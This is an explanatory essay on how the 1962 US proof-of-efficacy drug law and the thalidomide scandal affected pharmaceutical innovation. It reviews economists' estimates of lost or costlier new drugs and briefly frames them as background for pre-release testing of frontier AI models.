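# What proof-of-efficacy rules did to drug innovation, and what that implies for testing AI models

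## What the 1962 law changed and how drug approval works

Before selling a new medicine in the United States, a company must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe and that it works. Companies have had to show safety since 1938. The Drug Amendments of 1962, often called the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, added the efficacy requirement, under which a company must also show that a drug does what the company claims. The number of new drugs fell sharply at about the same time, and economists have disagreed since 1973 about how much of the fall the law caused. The efficacy requirement's effect is hard to isolate, partly because Congress changed several things at once.

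### The law of 1938

The first general federal law on food and drugs, passed in 1906, dealt mainly with honest labelling. In 1937 a Tennessee company, Massengill, sold a liquid medicine for infections that killed more than 100 people because its solvent was a toxic chemical related to antifreeze. The economic historian Marc Law points out that earlier reform bills would not have required any check on drugs before sale. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required a maker to file a "new drug application", with evidence that the drug was safe for its stated use, before selling a new drug.

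Before 1962, according to Seidman's 1977 essay *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA did not reject its application within sixty days, and the FDA could reject it only on limited grounds. Drugs still being tested were almost entirely outside the system. A company could give an unapproved drug to "qualified" doctors, who could give it to patients with practically no supervision.

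The FDA sometimes considered efficacy before 1962. Almost any powerful drug can do harm, and whether the harm is acceptable depends on what the patient gains. According to FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, the agency asked for proof that some drugs against deadly conditions worked, reasoning that a worthless drug is unsafe when a proven treatment exists. But it had no general power to demand such proof. Reviews also took longer than the sixty-day limit suggested. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (1977), put the average review before 1962 at seven months.

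### Thalidomide

Kefauver began Senate hearings on the drug industry in 1959, and his first concern was price. He wanted to force companies to license their patents to competitors after three years, for a royalty of at most 8% of sales (Hemphill and Sampat 2025, *Patents, Innovation, and Competition in Pharmaceuticals*). Some doctors complained instead that heavy marketing led their colleagues to prescribe drugs of little value. Kefauver's bill made slow progress until the summer of 1962.

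The German firm Chemie Grünenthal introduced thalidomide as a sedative in 1956. Doctors in dozens of countries prescribed it, often to pregnant women for morning sickness. In September 1960 the American licensee, the William S. Merrell Company, applied to the FDA to sell it. Frances Kelsey, the newly hired medical officer who reviewed the application, found the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more despite constant pressure from the company, according to FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe limb malformations in newborns. Thousands of children were affected worldwide. They had neither bought nor used the drug, so their injuries were a harm to third parties, which economists call an externality.

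Merrell never got approval to sell the drug, but it did not need approval to distribute it for "research". According to Seidman, Merrell sent more than 2.5 million tablets to 1,200 doctors, and about 20,000 Americans took them, including 624 who were reported as pregnant. Counts of the American victims differ. Seidman reports ten children whose mothers took US-distributed tablets in the first three months of pregnancy, while the FDA identified 17 cases nationwide.

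The news saved Kefauver's bill. Within a few weeks, President Kennedy went from opposing it to calling it too weak, according to *Two Thalidomide Disasters* (Hooper and Henderson, 2024). The bill became law on October 10, 1962, without its price controls.

### The four changes

The best-known change is the efficacy requirement. The U.S. Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962) requires the government to refuse an application if there is no "substantial evidence" that the drug will have the effect its maker claims. Congress defined the term as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", carried out by qualified experts, from which such experts could fairly conclude that the drug works as claimed. Testimonials from satisfied doctors were no longer enough. The test applies to the uses on the proposed label, so the regulated unit (what an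 approval covers) is a drug for a particular use, not the molecule itself. The efficacy rule also applied to drugs already on sale, which the FDA then had to check.

Congress also regulated the testing of experimental drugs on patients, which was how thalidomide had reached 20,000 people. The government could now require reports of animal and other laboratory tests before anyone gave a new drug to patients. It could also require signed commitments from the doctors who ran the trials, and records of the results. Doctors had to tell patients that a drug was experimental and get their consent, unless the doctors judged this not feasible or against the patient's interests.

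The 1962 law moved regulation of prescription drug advertising from the Federal Trade Commission, the general consumer-protection agency, to the FDA. Every advertisement now had to include a brief, accurate summary of the drug's side effects, its effectiveness and the conditions in which a patient should not take it. Companies did not normally need the FDA to approve the text beforehand.

Finally, Congress abolished automatic clearance. The government now had 180 days, or longer if the applicant agreed, to approve a drug or offer the applicant a hearing, and no drug could go on sale without approval. Delays by slow or overworked reviewers, which had let drugs through by default under the old law, now kept them off the market.

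The act also had other provisions, including manufacturing standards and a requirement that companies report what they learned about a drug after its release. The efficacy requirement for new drugs and the end of automatic clearance took effect on the day of enactment, and the rules on human testing followed in May 1963. Because these changes came within seven months of each other, annual counts of new drugs cannot show their separate effects.

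Economists also cannot easily separate the law's effects from the scandal's. Thalidomide would have frightened doctors, companies and FDA reviewers even if Congress had done nothing, and frightened reviewers can delay a drug under almost any statute. Estimates of "the effect of 1962" therefore usually cover the combined effect of proof of efficacy, supervised trials, restricted advertising, compulsory approval and a more cautious climate, not the effect of the efficacy requirement alone.

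### Did the law fit the disaster?

Critics of the FDA argue that requiring proof of efficacy did not address the problem with thalidomide. Hooper, a consultant to drug companies, and Henderson, an economist, point out that the drug did what its makers claimed but maimed children. That was a safety failure, and the FDA had been able to reject unsafe drugs since 1938. They also cite the drug researchers William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who believe that even the 1962 rules would not have stopped thalidomide, because tests on the usual laboratory rodents did not reveal the harm and a trial of ordinary size might have missed it.

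The critics are right that the efficacy requirement would not have prevented the thalidomide disaster, because better proof that the drug worked as a sedative would not have revealed that it caused birth defects. Their argument is weaker against the act as a whole. The American victims whose mothers took Merrell's tablets were harmed through unsupervised distribution, which the rules on human testing addressed. The act also ended automatic clearance, so keeping the next such drug off the market would not depend on one stubborn reviewer. Efficacy can also matter to a judgement of safety. An FDA lawyer told Seidman that thalidomide would be on the market if it cured leukemia. Doctors now prescribe it, with a warning against use in pregnancy, for complications of leprosy and for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer.

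### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

The path that a drug follows today grew out of these rules. A company first studies a substance in the laboratory and in animals. It then asks the FDA for permission to test it in people, submitting the animal data, details of manufacture and the plan of the proposed trials. The agency has 30 days to respond and can impose a "clinical hold" if the risk to volunteers looks unreasonable, though it rarely does. The trials follow in phases, for which FDA's *Step 3* gives these typical figures:

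| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Early evidence of efficacy, more data on side effects | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Show whether the drug benefits a specific group of patients | 25–30% |

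If each percentage is a share of the drugs that entered that phase, only six or seven of every hundred drugs that begin human trials pass all three phases. This is consistent with Grabowski and Vernon, who cite a figure of under ten percent for the years after 1962.

After the trials, the company files a new drug application. Physicians, statisticians, pharmacologists and chemists at the FDA review the data, and the agency either approves the drug for the uses on its label or declines to approve it. Once a drug is on sale, doctors may also prescribe it for other uses.

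The last stage is post-market monitoring, the collection of evidence about a product after its release. It includes "phase 4" studies of several thousand patients. Monitoring is needed because even a large trial includes far fewer people than will eventually take the drug. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has about a 26% chance of including even one case.

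The amount of proof that counts as "substantial" has changed. For decades the FDA's standard was two successful trials. In February 2026 its leaders announced that the default would be one adequate and well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence of other kinds. Congress had permitted this since 1997, as Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* explains, and the announcement partly formalized existing practice. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 onward the most common number of studies behind an approval was one. The economists who studied the 1960s and 1970s were therefore measuring the effects of a stricter efficacy requirement than today's.

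Page counts that Seidman reproduces from one company, Parke-Davis, give a sense of how much paperwork the early requirements demanded. The company's application for an epinephrine product in 1938 was 27 pages long, one for an expectorant in 1948 was 73, and one for a new drug in 1958 was 430. The application for the contraceptive Norlestrin in 1962 had 12,370 pages, and the one for the anesthetic ketamine in 1968 had slightly more than 72,000, bound in 167 volumes. The drugs differ, and a contraceptive for healthy women would need more evidence than a cough medicine under any rules. Parke-Davis must also have done much of the Norlestrin work before the law was signed in October 1962, so some of the growth probably had other causes.

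### Errors, effects and the missing comparison

A regulator can err by approving a bad product or by delaying a good one. Requiring stricter proof makes the first error rarer and the second more common, unless the tests themselves improve. The harm from wrongful approval is easier to see. The victims of thalidomide could be identified, whereas a patient who dies because a drug is still in trials looks like any other patient who died of the disease. Seidman found some critics sure that the FDA approved drugs too readily and others sure that it rejected them too readily, and saw no obvious way to decide between them.

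Economists have tried to measure the law's effect on innovation by counting new drugs. They usually count new chemical entities (NCEs), which are drugs whose active ingredient has not been marketed before. This excludes new doses, new combinations and copies of old drugs, but it counts a trivial addition to a class that already has many drugs the same as a cure. According to Grabowski and Vernon, American companies introduced 233 NCEs from 1957 to 1961 and 93 from 1962 to 1966.

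We cannot tell what the law did from the drop alone, because nobody can observe how many drugs would have appeared without the law. Perhaps chemists had already made the easy discoveries of the postwar years and the number of new drugs would have fallen anyway, a hypothesis that Grabowski and Vernon call the depletion of research opportunities. Every study of the 1962 law is therefore only as reliable as its estimate of how many drugs would have appeared without it.

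The law may have led to fewer drugs because companies dropped projects whose sales would no longer cover the cost of the trials. Drugs for rare diseases are the most likely examples. Long trials also use up patent life. In Hemphill and Sampat's example, a company that received a 17-year patent in 1970 and finished its trials in 1975 had only 12 years left to sell the drug without competition.

Or the same drugs may have come later. If companies would have launched 40 drugs a year and each now needs three more years of testing, launches fall to zero for three years and then return to 40 a year. Patients wait longer for every new drug, but they eventually get all of them. Economists use the term "drug lag" for how much later patients in one country get a drug than patients in another.

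The law may also have changed which drugs companies developed. Companies may have dropped products that could not pass a fair test, in which case patients lost little, or moved their money toward diseases in which trials give quick answers. Some trials are quick because they use a surrogate endpoint, a fast measurement such as tumour size that stands in for the outcome that matters, such as survival. The mix of drugs could change in these ways without changing the number of NCEs.

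### Terms for the comparison with AI

Drug licensing is the standard example of approval regulation, in which a regulator requires tests and uses the results to permit or forbid release. Some people want something similar for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The tests would be model evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do, before or after release. People compare the two fields because both involve products whose worst effects may appear only after wide use, and because drug regulators have more than sixty years of experience requiring proof before release.

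## Peltzman's 1973 estimate of the drugs that never appeared

In 1973 Sam Peltzman, an economist then at the University of California, Los Angeles, published *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, a cost-benefit analysis of the 1962 law. He estimated that the law had cut the number of new drugs by about 60% and that patients had lost far more from the missing drugs than they had saved by not buying useless ones.

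### How many new drugs there were

In Peltzman's data, companies introduced an average of 42 NCEs a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. The average rose from 39 a year in 1951–54 to 42 in 1955–58 and 44 in 1959–62, then fell abruptly to 17 in 1963–66 and was 15 in 1967–70. Lesser novelties, such as new combinations of old ingredients and old ingredients under new brand names, fell from 298 a year in 1951–62 to 94 in 1963–70. But their decline began before the law, from 352 a year in 1955–58 to 239 in 1959–62.

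Other counts give different figures:

| Series | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peltzman | 42 a year (1951–62) | 16 a year (1963–70) | 62% |
| Grabowski and Vernon | 233 in 1957–61, or 47 a year | 93 in 1962–66, or 19 a year | 60% |
| Grabowski and Vernon | 233 in 1957–61, or 47 a year | 76 in 1967–71, or 15 a year | 67% |
| FDA | 19 a year (1951–62) | 13 a year (1963–70) | 30% |

Grabowski and Vernon took their numbers from the annual lists of Paul de Haen, a private compiler. Their starting level is higher than Peltzman's partly because they leave out the early 1950s. They also group 1962 with the later years, although the law took effect only in October. Peltzman's average implies about 68 new drugs for 1963–66, so if the two series count drugs the same way, about 25 of Grabowski and Vernon's 93 belong to 1962. The annual number would then have fallen by almost half in 1962,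 when the old rules still applied for most of the year.

The FDA's *Summary of NDA Approvals & Receipts, 1938 to the present* gives much lower figures for the years before 1962. The agency counts approvals, not launches, and its years then ran from July to June, but these differences cannot explain a gap of more than two to one. In 1974 the FDA's commissioner gave Congress a count of 360 new drugs for 1951–62. The agency's current list has 228 for the same years, and it is no longer clear why the agency removed the others. The list also drops from 32 drugs in 1950 to 10 in 1951, when it switches from de Haen's count to the FDA's own.

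Every series shows fewer new drugs after 1962, and the counts for those later years are roughly the same. The series differ in how many of the earlier products are counted as really new, which determines whether the fall was closer to a third or to two-thirds.

### How Peltzman estimated the missing drugs

Peltzman forecast how many drugs companies would have launched without the rules. He didn't assume they would have kept launching 42 a year, as one would in a simple before-and-after comparison. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas call his approach a "demand pull" model, because in it companies respond to demand for medicine by launching new drugs, after a lag while they develop them. His measures of demand included the number of prescriptions outside hospitals and spending on doctors' services.

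Peltzman fitted his equation to the years 1948–62 to estimate how many NCEs usually followed a given change in demand. He then entered the actual demand figures for the years after 1962 and got a forecast of about 41 NCEs a year. The actual number was 16, about 25 a year fewer, or 200 over the eight years to 1970. He attributed the whole gap to the law.

Reason's *Trends*, a 1973 summary in a libertarian magazine, reports that the model correctly "predicted" the main changes in innovation before 1962. This is weak support, because Peltzman had fitted the equation to those same years. The forecast of 41 is also close to the earlier average of 42, so the model gives nearly the same answer as the simple comparison. The model is mainly useful for showing that weak demand probably did not cause the drop.

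The result depends heavily on the forecast of what would have happened from 1963 to 1970 without the law. The table below changes only that forecast and keeps the actual figure of 16 a year.

| Assumption | Expected per year | Missing per year | Missing in eight years | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peltzman's forecast | 41 | 25 | 200 | 61% |
| Output stays at its late-1950s peak of about 50 | 50 | 34 | 272 | 68% |
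| Output falls by three drugs a year from 42 | 28.5 | 12.5 | 100 | 44% |

The law appears to have prevented 272 drugs if the peak is the baseline, or 100 if a modest decline had already begun. In the second case, the industry would have been down to 18 new drugs a year by 1970 even without the law.

From fiscal 1956 to fiscal 1962, before Congress passed the law, the FDA's count of drugs with new ingredients showed no clear trend, and Peltzman's count rose slightly. Approvals of new drug applications of all kinds fell from 346 to 109 in the FDA's table over the same years. That is some evidence of an earlier decline, but most of those applications were for combinations and copies.

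A gradual decline is also a poor explanation for the whole drop. To account for all the missing drugs, output would have had to fall by almost six drugs a year, which would have taken it below zero by 1970. Instead, output dropped suddenly and then stayed roughly level. That pattern suggests a shock in about 1962, which could have been the law, the thalidomide scandal or both.

### What the missing drugs were worth

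Peltzman valued the drugs by their consumer surplus, which is the difference between the most buyers would pay for something and what they do pay. On a graph, it is the area below the demand curve and above the price.

Supporters of the law believed that exaggerated advertising led doctors to prescribe new drugs too often. Peltzman reasoned that if they were right, demand for a drug should fall once doctors had some experience with it, and the size of the fall should show how much money patients had wasted.

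Suppose that a new drug costs $5 per prescription. Doctors write 100 prescriptions in the first year but only 60 in the fourth at the same price, because they have learned that the drug is less useful than its maker claimed. Suppose that each $1 increase in price reduces demand by ten prescriptions. The 40 mistaken prescriptions cost patients $200 but are worth only $120 to them, a waste of $80. The other 60 prescriptions are worth $180 more to patients than they cost. If a regulator blocks the drug, patients avoid the $80 waste but lose the $180 benefit.

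Peltzman used prices and market shares to estimate the demand for new drugs shortly after their introduction and again four years later. According to Seidman, Peltzman found little difference and concluded that doctors had not wasted much on ineffective drugs before 1962. He got a similar result for drugs introduced after 1962.

He also found that initial demand for new drugs was lower after 1962 than before. He considered this a loss because he thought doctors were prescribing too little now that companies could tell them less. A supporter of the law could instead call it a success, since doctors were no longer hearing exaggerated claims. Peltzman's interpretation depends on his earlier finding that experience did not change doctors' minds, which suggests that demand before 1962 had not been inflated.

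By Seidman's account, Peltzman estimated that patients gained about $100 million a year from lower spending on ineffective drugs. They lost $300–400 million a year from having fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million because existing drugs faced less competition and cost more. The net loss was therefore $250–350 million a year. An earlier version of the study, summarized in Reason, put the loss at $250–500 million, or 5–10% of what Americans spent on drugs. The published abstract likewise compares the law to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases, although the government collected no money.

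The $300–400 million is the loss before subtracting the benefits, and it measures what drugs were worth to buyers, not how many people fell ill. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile, misdescribed it as a net cost "in terms of sickness and death".

The total leaves out rare disasters and breakthroughs, which Peltzman considered separately. They need a separate calculation because the demand for a sedative like thalidomide does not reflect its harm to unborn children. He estimated that preventing a similar disaster through two more years of testing would be worth about $100 million. Delaying a breakthrough like streptomycin, an antibiotic that treats tuberculosis, would cost about $1 billion, and he thought such a delay was at least as likely. Seidman calls this part of the analysis highly speculative, because nobody knew how often either would happen or how to put a dollar value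 on death and disease.

### Objections and replies

Peltzman's model leaves out changes on the supply side. Grabowski and colleagues point out that the gap between the forecast and actual numbers of new drugs would therefore include the effects of a shortage of research opportunities, or of advances in toxicology that made careful testing more expensive. An executive at the drug company Eli Lilly argued that companies would have adopted many of the new tests anyway, to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. The economist Stanley Lebergott told the Senate that the thalidomide scandal alone would have kept some risky drugs out of testing, even if the FDA's staff had done no work for the next couple of years.

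Peltzman had a partial answer. The economist Casey Mulligan (2021) notes in *Peltzman Revisited* that Peltzman also compared the United States with Britain and found that American NCEs fell by 54% relative to British ones, which a worldwide shortage of ideas would not explain. (Later economists used the British comparison much more.) The low numbers also lasted through the end of the 1960s, longer than one would expect from a brief panic. But a lasting change in attitudes after thalidomide would produce the same pattern.

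The FDA objected to Peltzman's count, telling the Senate that the number of "truly important" new drugs had been stable for 22 years, so the missing ones must have been minor. Peltzman replied that the FDA's criteria were highly subjective, and that an unpublished version of the agency's own list showed a statistically significant shift. Grabowski and colleagues add that most academic lists of important drugs also show a decline.

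Sales figures give no sign that the missing drugs were mostly trivial. Drugs introduced in 1957–61 made up 20% of all prescription drug sales at the end of that period, whereas those introduced in 1967–71 made up only 5.5%. This 72% fall was slightly larger than the fall in the number of drugs, so the average new drug's share of the market also fell, from about 0.09% to 0.07%. If the law had mainly removed drugs that few doctors wanted, the average share should have risen. Sales are an imperfect measure of importance, however, since a cure for a rare disease may sell very little.

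A more serious objection is that doctors' demand may be a poor measure of whether drugs work. Doctors do not pay for the drugs they prescribe, and they get much of their information from the manufacturer. Seidman doubts that they learn much from experience without large controlled experiments. A patient who recovers after taking a pill might have recovered anyway. *The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process*, a reply to Peltzman presented at a 2016 conference, calls drugs "credence goods", products whose quality buyers cannot easily judge even after using them. It argues that without a referee, companies that run cheap, poor trials would outcompete those that pay for good ones.

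If doctors cannot tell which drugs work, demand for a useless drug may stay steady for years, so steady demand does not show that there was little waste. Peltzman told the Senate that a drug with real merit ought to sell better than the average drug, but that he was not claiming popularity proves scientific merit. That is a reasonable reply to the FDA's argument about important drugs, but it does not show that doctors stop prescribing bad ones.

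Peltzman also used the judgements of hospitals, expert panels employed by state welfare agencies, and the American Medical Association's Council on Drugs. According to Grabowski and colleagues, these suggested that fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after 1962. Mulligan reports that drugs the association rated ineffective did lose market share after their introduction, so doctors were learning something. Such drugs were more common before 1963 but had a somewhat larger share of sales afterwards. The expert ratings make Peltzman's conclusion more plausible than the demand curves alone do, but the official review of drugs already on sale is a separate and more direct test.

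McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on Peltzman's article under the same title, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, in the *Journal of Political Economy*, where the original had appeared. Peltzman replied in the same volume, but the exchange did not produce a consensus. Seidman quotes a government economist who reviewed the subject and concluded that the available evidence did not allow "firm judgments" about the law's overall effect on consumers.

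### How policymakers received the study

The study became famous before the journal published it. In January 1973 Milton Friedman described the earlier version in his *Newsweek* column and suggested that the government should perhaps abolish the FDA. Senator Gaylord Nelson, whose subcommittee had long been interested in the drug industry, responded with five days of hearings in February and March. His staff told Seidman that they saw the hearings as a chance to refute the critics and considered Peltzman's findings "dangerous".

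FDA officials testified first. They said no one could put a dollar value on a child born without arms or legs. They also said the benefits of regulation far outweighed its risks, but did not try to measure either.

Nelson then pressed Peltzman to name one significant drug that was available in Britain but not in the United States, and told him that without one he had no case. Peltzman answered that he was not a pharmacologist, but he mentioned two British heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol. The FDA considered propranolol, a similar drug sold in the United States, an adequate substitute, but some patients with asthma or heart failure could not take it. British doctors later discovered further side effects of the two British drugs. Nelson's test did not fit the study, because Peltzman's estimate included drugs that companies had never developed because of the law, and nobody could list those.

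According to Seidman, the senators and the FDA mostly dismissed the study without examining it, so the hearings did not settle whether it was right. His account is more convincing than Reason's claim that Peltzman left the hearings "unscathed". One senior FDA official told Seidman that "an economic analysis is kind of ridiculous". The agency paid more attention to William Wardell, a pharmacologist who compared specific drugs in the two countries and discussed their medical uses.

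Economists in the White House were more receptive. The 1975 *Economic Report of the President* cited Peltzman when it argued that existing laws were "imposing significant costs on the economy", and Mulligan found that the 1987 and 1989 reports also cited Peltzman. Congress did not repeal the efficacy requirement.

*Neoliberal pharmaceutical science and the Chicago School of Economics* uses archival evidence to link the drug industry's political mobilization in the 1970s to the Chicago School, the free-market tradition in which Peltzman worked. This link may help explain why Peltzman's study spread so widely, but it does not affect whether his forecast of 41 drugs a year was correct.

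### Mulligan's applications to generics and vaccines

Peltzman's hardest task was to work out how many of the missing drugs would have been useless. Mulligan looked for cases where this is easier. One is generic drugs, copies of drugs whose patents have expired. The FDA has already found the originals effective, and doctors have used them for years, so keeping copies off the market does little to protect patients from ineffective drugs.

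In 2017 the FDA, under a new commissioner, began prioritising generics in markets with little competition. It approved 1,754 generic applications in the two years from May 2017, compared with 1,286 in the previous two. Retail drug prices rose 3.7% relative to other prices in the earlier period and fell 1.5% in the later one. Mulligan acknowledges that other things may have contributed, including changes in enrolment in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes.

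He then used a model to compare the benefits and drawbacks of admitting more manufacturers. Competition lowers prices, but each new manufacturer has to pay for an application, and lower profits after the patent expires give companies less reason to invent drugs. In the model, the first generic brings buyers and sellers a gain equal to 47% of the inventor's profit under patent, but application costs use up 41%, and the loss of future innovation outweighs the rest. The second and third generics bring net gains because they lower prices further and add little or nothing to total application costs.

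Mulligan estimates that the increase in generic competition from 2012 to 2020 was worth about 1% of a drug's revenue under patent. He puts Peltzman's estimate for the 1962 law at about 8% of industry revenue. The figure for generics depends on how strongly innovation responds to profit. Mulligan infers this response by assuming that patents already lasted for the best possible length of time, rather than measuring it directly.

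His other case is the COVID-19 vaccines, for which he estimates what a six-month delay would have cost the United States. The simplest version multiplies 250,000 deaths by the vaccines' 90% effectiveness and by $2.1 million per death, a low value because many of the victims were old or already ill. This comes to about $470 billion. A second method adds the value of the work, schooling and other activities that people give up to avoid infection, which raises the estimate to between $0.7 trillion and $2 trillion, depending on how far a vaccine reduces deaths and revives the economy.

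Mulligan also argues that people who cannot get an approved treatment may turn to worse alternatives that the FDA does not regulate. During the pandemic, for example, school districts closed schools without having to prove that this was safe or effective, and one adult in five skipped or delayed medical care for a serious problem. Peltzman's calculation did not include such effects, so it may have understated the harm from delay.

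The vaccine estimate, however, measures the loss from withholding a vaccine already known to work, because Mulligan's figure of 90% effectiveness relies on the clinical trials. Moderna had made its first batch for human trials by February 7, 2020, and the FDA authorized the vaccine on December 18. For most of that time nobody knew whether it worked, so the estimate does not measure the loss from waiting for proof, which the efficacy requirement makes companies do.

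## Comparisons with Britain, between firms and over time

Peltzman forecast new drugs from demand alone, so he attributed the whole shortfall after 1962 to the law. Other economists tried to separate the law's effect from other changes at the time by comparing the United States with Britain, some classes of drugs with others, and small companies with large ones. The best-known of these studies estimates that regulation roughly doubled the cost of a new drug in the 1960s. But costs were also rising in Britain, they had been rising in America before 1962, and they kept rising for decades.

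### Five explanations for the decline

In 1978 Grabowski and colleagues listed five explanations for the fall in new drugs. The last column of this table shows whether each should also have affected Britain.

| Explanation | Why there would be fewer new drugs | Effect in Britain? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Companies must run more trials and wait longer for approval | Smaller, since Britain did not require proof of efficacy until 1971 |
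| Fewer marginal drugs | Only useless or trivial drugs disappeared | Little, if the American law removed them |
| Depleted research opportunities | Chemists had already made the easy discoveries | Yes |
| Caution after thalidomide | Doctors and companies became warier of new drugs | Yes |
| Costlier safety science | Companies adopted better and more expensive tests | Yes |

Comparing the United States with Britain can help separate the effect of regulation on drug innovation from the effects of depleted research opportunities, caution and better safety science. But the comparison doesn't show whether the drugs lost to regulation were any good.

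Cohen, Katz and Beck (1975), in *Innovation and Foreign Investment Behavior of the U.S. Pharmaceutical Industry*, rated the new drugs of 22 American companies as innovative or imitative. Their annual figures add up to 30 innovative drugs in 1963–67 and 18 in 1968–72, so the number fell during the decade after the law. But the ratings begin in 1963, so they can't be compared with the years before the law to show whether it caused a drop.

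The FDA came to favour the depletion hypothesis. Its commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, told the Senate that doctors now had antibiotics, diuretics, tranquilizers and many other drugs unknown a generation earlier. Many of these drug classes already contained several similar drugs, so another was unlikely to be much better. Supporters of this view added that the diseases that still lacked good treatments were the ones scientists understood least. Schmidt also pointed out that new drugs had become rarer in England, France and Germany. Sceptics replied that governments were spending heavily on basic medical research, which should have opened new opportunities.

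Cohen and colleagues found some support for depletion. The research cost of each new drug grew by about 20% a year from 1951 to 1962, a sevenfold increase before the law could have had any effect. The later decline was also uneven. Between 1957–62 and 1963–67, the number of new drugs didn't change for antibiotics or cancer drugs, but it fell markedly in nine other categories, including antihistamines, corticosteroids and obesity drugs. Most of those nine already had well-established treatments.

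Their annual counts also make the drop look less sudden than Peltzman's four-year averages do. Companies introduced 63 NCEs in 1959, 45 in 1960, 39 in 1961, 27 in 1962 and 16 in 1963, whereas Peltzman combines the first four years into an average of 44. However, the 1959 peak was exceptional and the figures for 1960 and 1961 were normal for the 1950s, so the first clearly low year was 1962. The law can explain little of that year's drop unless companies or reviewers were already anticipating it.

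### Baily's equation

The economist Martin Baily made the first attempt to separate regulation from depletion statistically, in a 1972 article called *Research and Development Costs and Returns*. He treated the industry as a factory that turns research spending into new drugs and asked what had made it less productive. As Grabowski and colleagues report it, his equation for 1954–69 was:

log(N/E) = 4.71 − 1.34D − 0.039P

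N is the number of NCEs that American companies discovered and introduced in a year. E is their average research spending four to six years earlier, adjusted for inflation, so N/E is the number of drugs per dollar. D stands for regulation and equals 0 through 1961 and 1 from 1962 onward. P stands for depletion, which Baily measured by the average number of new drugs a year over an earlier seven-year period. He assumed that the more drugs companies had already introduced, the fewer were left to find.

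The coefficient on D implies that regulation multiplied the cost of a new drug by 3.8 (the exponential of 1.34). Depletion also raised the cost. If the earlier average rose from 30 drugs a year to 40, the next drug would cost 47% more. Both effects were statistically significant, and the equation fitted the data closely.

When Grabowski and colleagues added five more years of data, the depletion coefficient shrank from 0.039 to 0.003, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the regulation coefficient grew from 1.34 to 2.26. Taken literally, the new regulation coefficient means that regulation made each drug nearly ten times as expensive, which is hard to believe. More likely, P was a poor measure of depletion, and D, which marks every year from 1962, captured whatever P failed to explain.

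P was a poor measure partly because it accounted only for ideas being used up, not for new scientific knowledge. Like Peltzman's method, D also counted any lasting caution after thalidomide as regulation.

### Britain as a control group

Grabowski and colleagues also measured drugs per dollar, but used Britain to estimate what would have happened without the American law. British companies did a great deal of research, read the same journals and had the same testing methods. British doctors had prescribed thalidomide, so the scandal should have made them at least as cautious as American doctors.

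Britain's rules changed much less than America's in the 1960s. Before 1963, companies had to register new drugs with the Ministry of Health, and a committee classified them for doctors, mostly after they were on sale. In 1963 the government set up a committee to review drugs' safety before release, a step the United States had required since 1938. Britain did not require proof of efficacy until 1971, and its procedure for clearing human trials was voluntary until then.

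The researchers counted the drugs that laboratories in each country discovered and companies then introduced there. They divided each count by research spending about five years earlier.

| Period | American drugs per $100 million | British drugs per $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 23.2 | 40.8 |
| 1962–66 | 5.4 | 23.2 |
| 1966–70 | 3.9 | 14.4 |
| 1970–74 | 2.9 | 6.1 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, productivity fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If American productivity would otherwise have fallen as much as Britain's, something specific to the United States doubled the cost of a new drug. The timing is consistent with the law being the cause, because all of the extra American decline came between 1960–61 and 1962–66. After that, productivity fell slightly faster in Britain than in the United States.

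The paper then used a regression to make the comparison more precise. It estimated that British productivity declined by about 15% a year from 1960 to 1970. It assumed that American productivity would have declined at the same rate after 1960, and calculated the additional one-time drop from 1962 needed to fit the American data. That drop made each drug 2.3 times as expensive.

Other versions gave similar results. One used the average time the FDA took to approve a drug, which rose from 7 months before 1962 to 27 months from 1967, in place of the before-and-after variable, and gave a factor of 1.86. Allowing for longer development times lowered the two estimates slightly, to 2.16 and 1.83. The paper concluded that regulation had raised the cost per drug by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, and that this accounted for more than one-third of the total increase.

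"One-third" is easy to misread because the causes multiply rather than add. A threefold increase everywhere and a further twofold increase only in America make a sixfold increase in American costs. Without that twofold increase, a new drug in 1966–70 would have cost half as much.

These cost estimates imply a rough number of missing drugs, if we assume that companies would have spent the same amount on research without the law and that the law affected foreign and American drugs equally. Without the law, there would then have been 27 to 35 new drugs a year in 1967–70, rather than the 15 that Peltzman counted. There were 42 a year before the law, so regulation would account for 12 to 20 of the 27 missing drugs a year, and other causes for the rest.

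### Was Britain a good control?

Some problems with the comparison would make the authors underestimate the effect of the American law. They attributed the entire British decline to causes other than regulation, although Britain had introduced safety reviews in 1963. They found no statistically significant drop in British productivity then, but they had only eleven years of data, so this is weak evidence that the reviews had no effect. Their best estimate was that British costs had jumped by about 40%.

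British companies also sold drugs in the United States, so the American rules made some British research more expensive. Danzon and Keuffel (2014), in *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry*, think the estimate is therefore probably conservative. America was the largest market, so its rules would have affected the incentives of companies everywhere.

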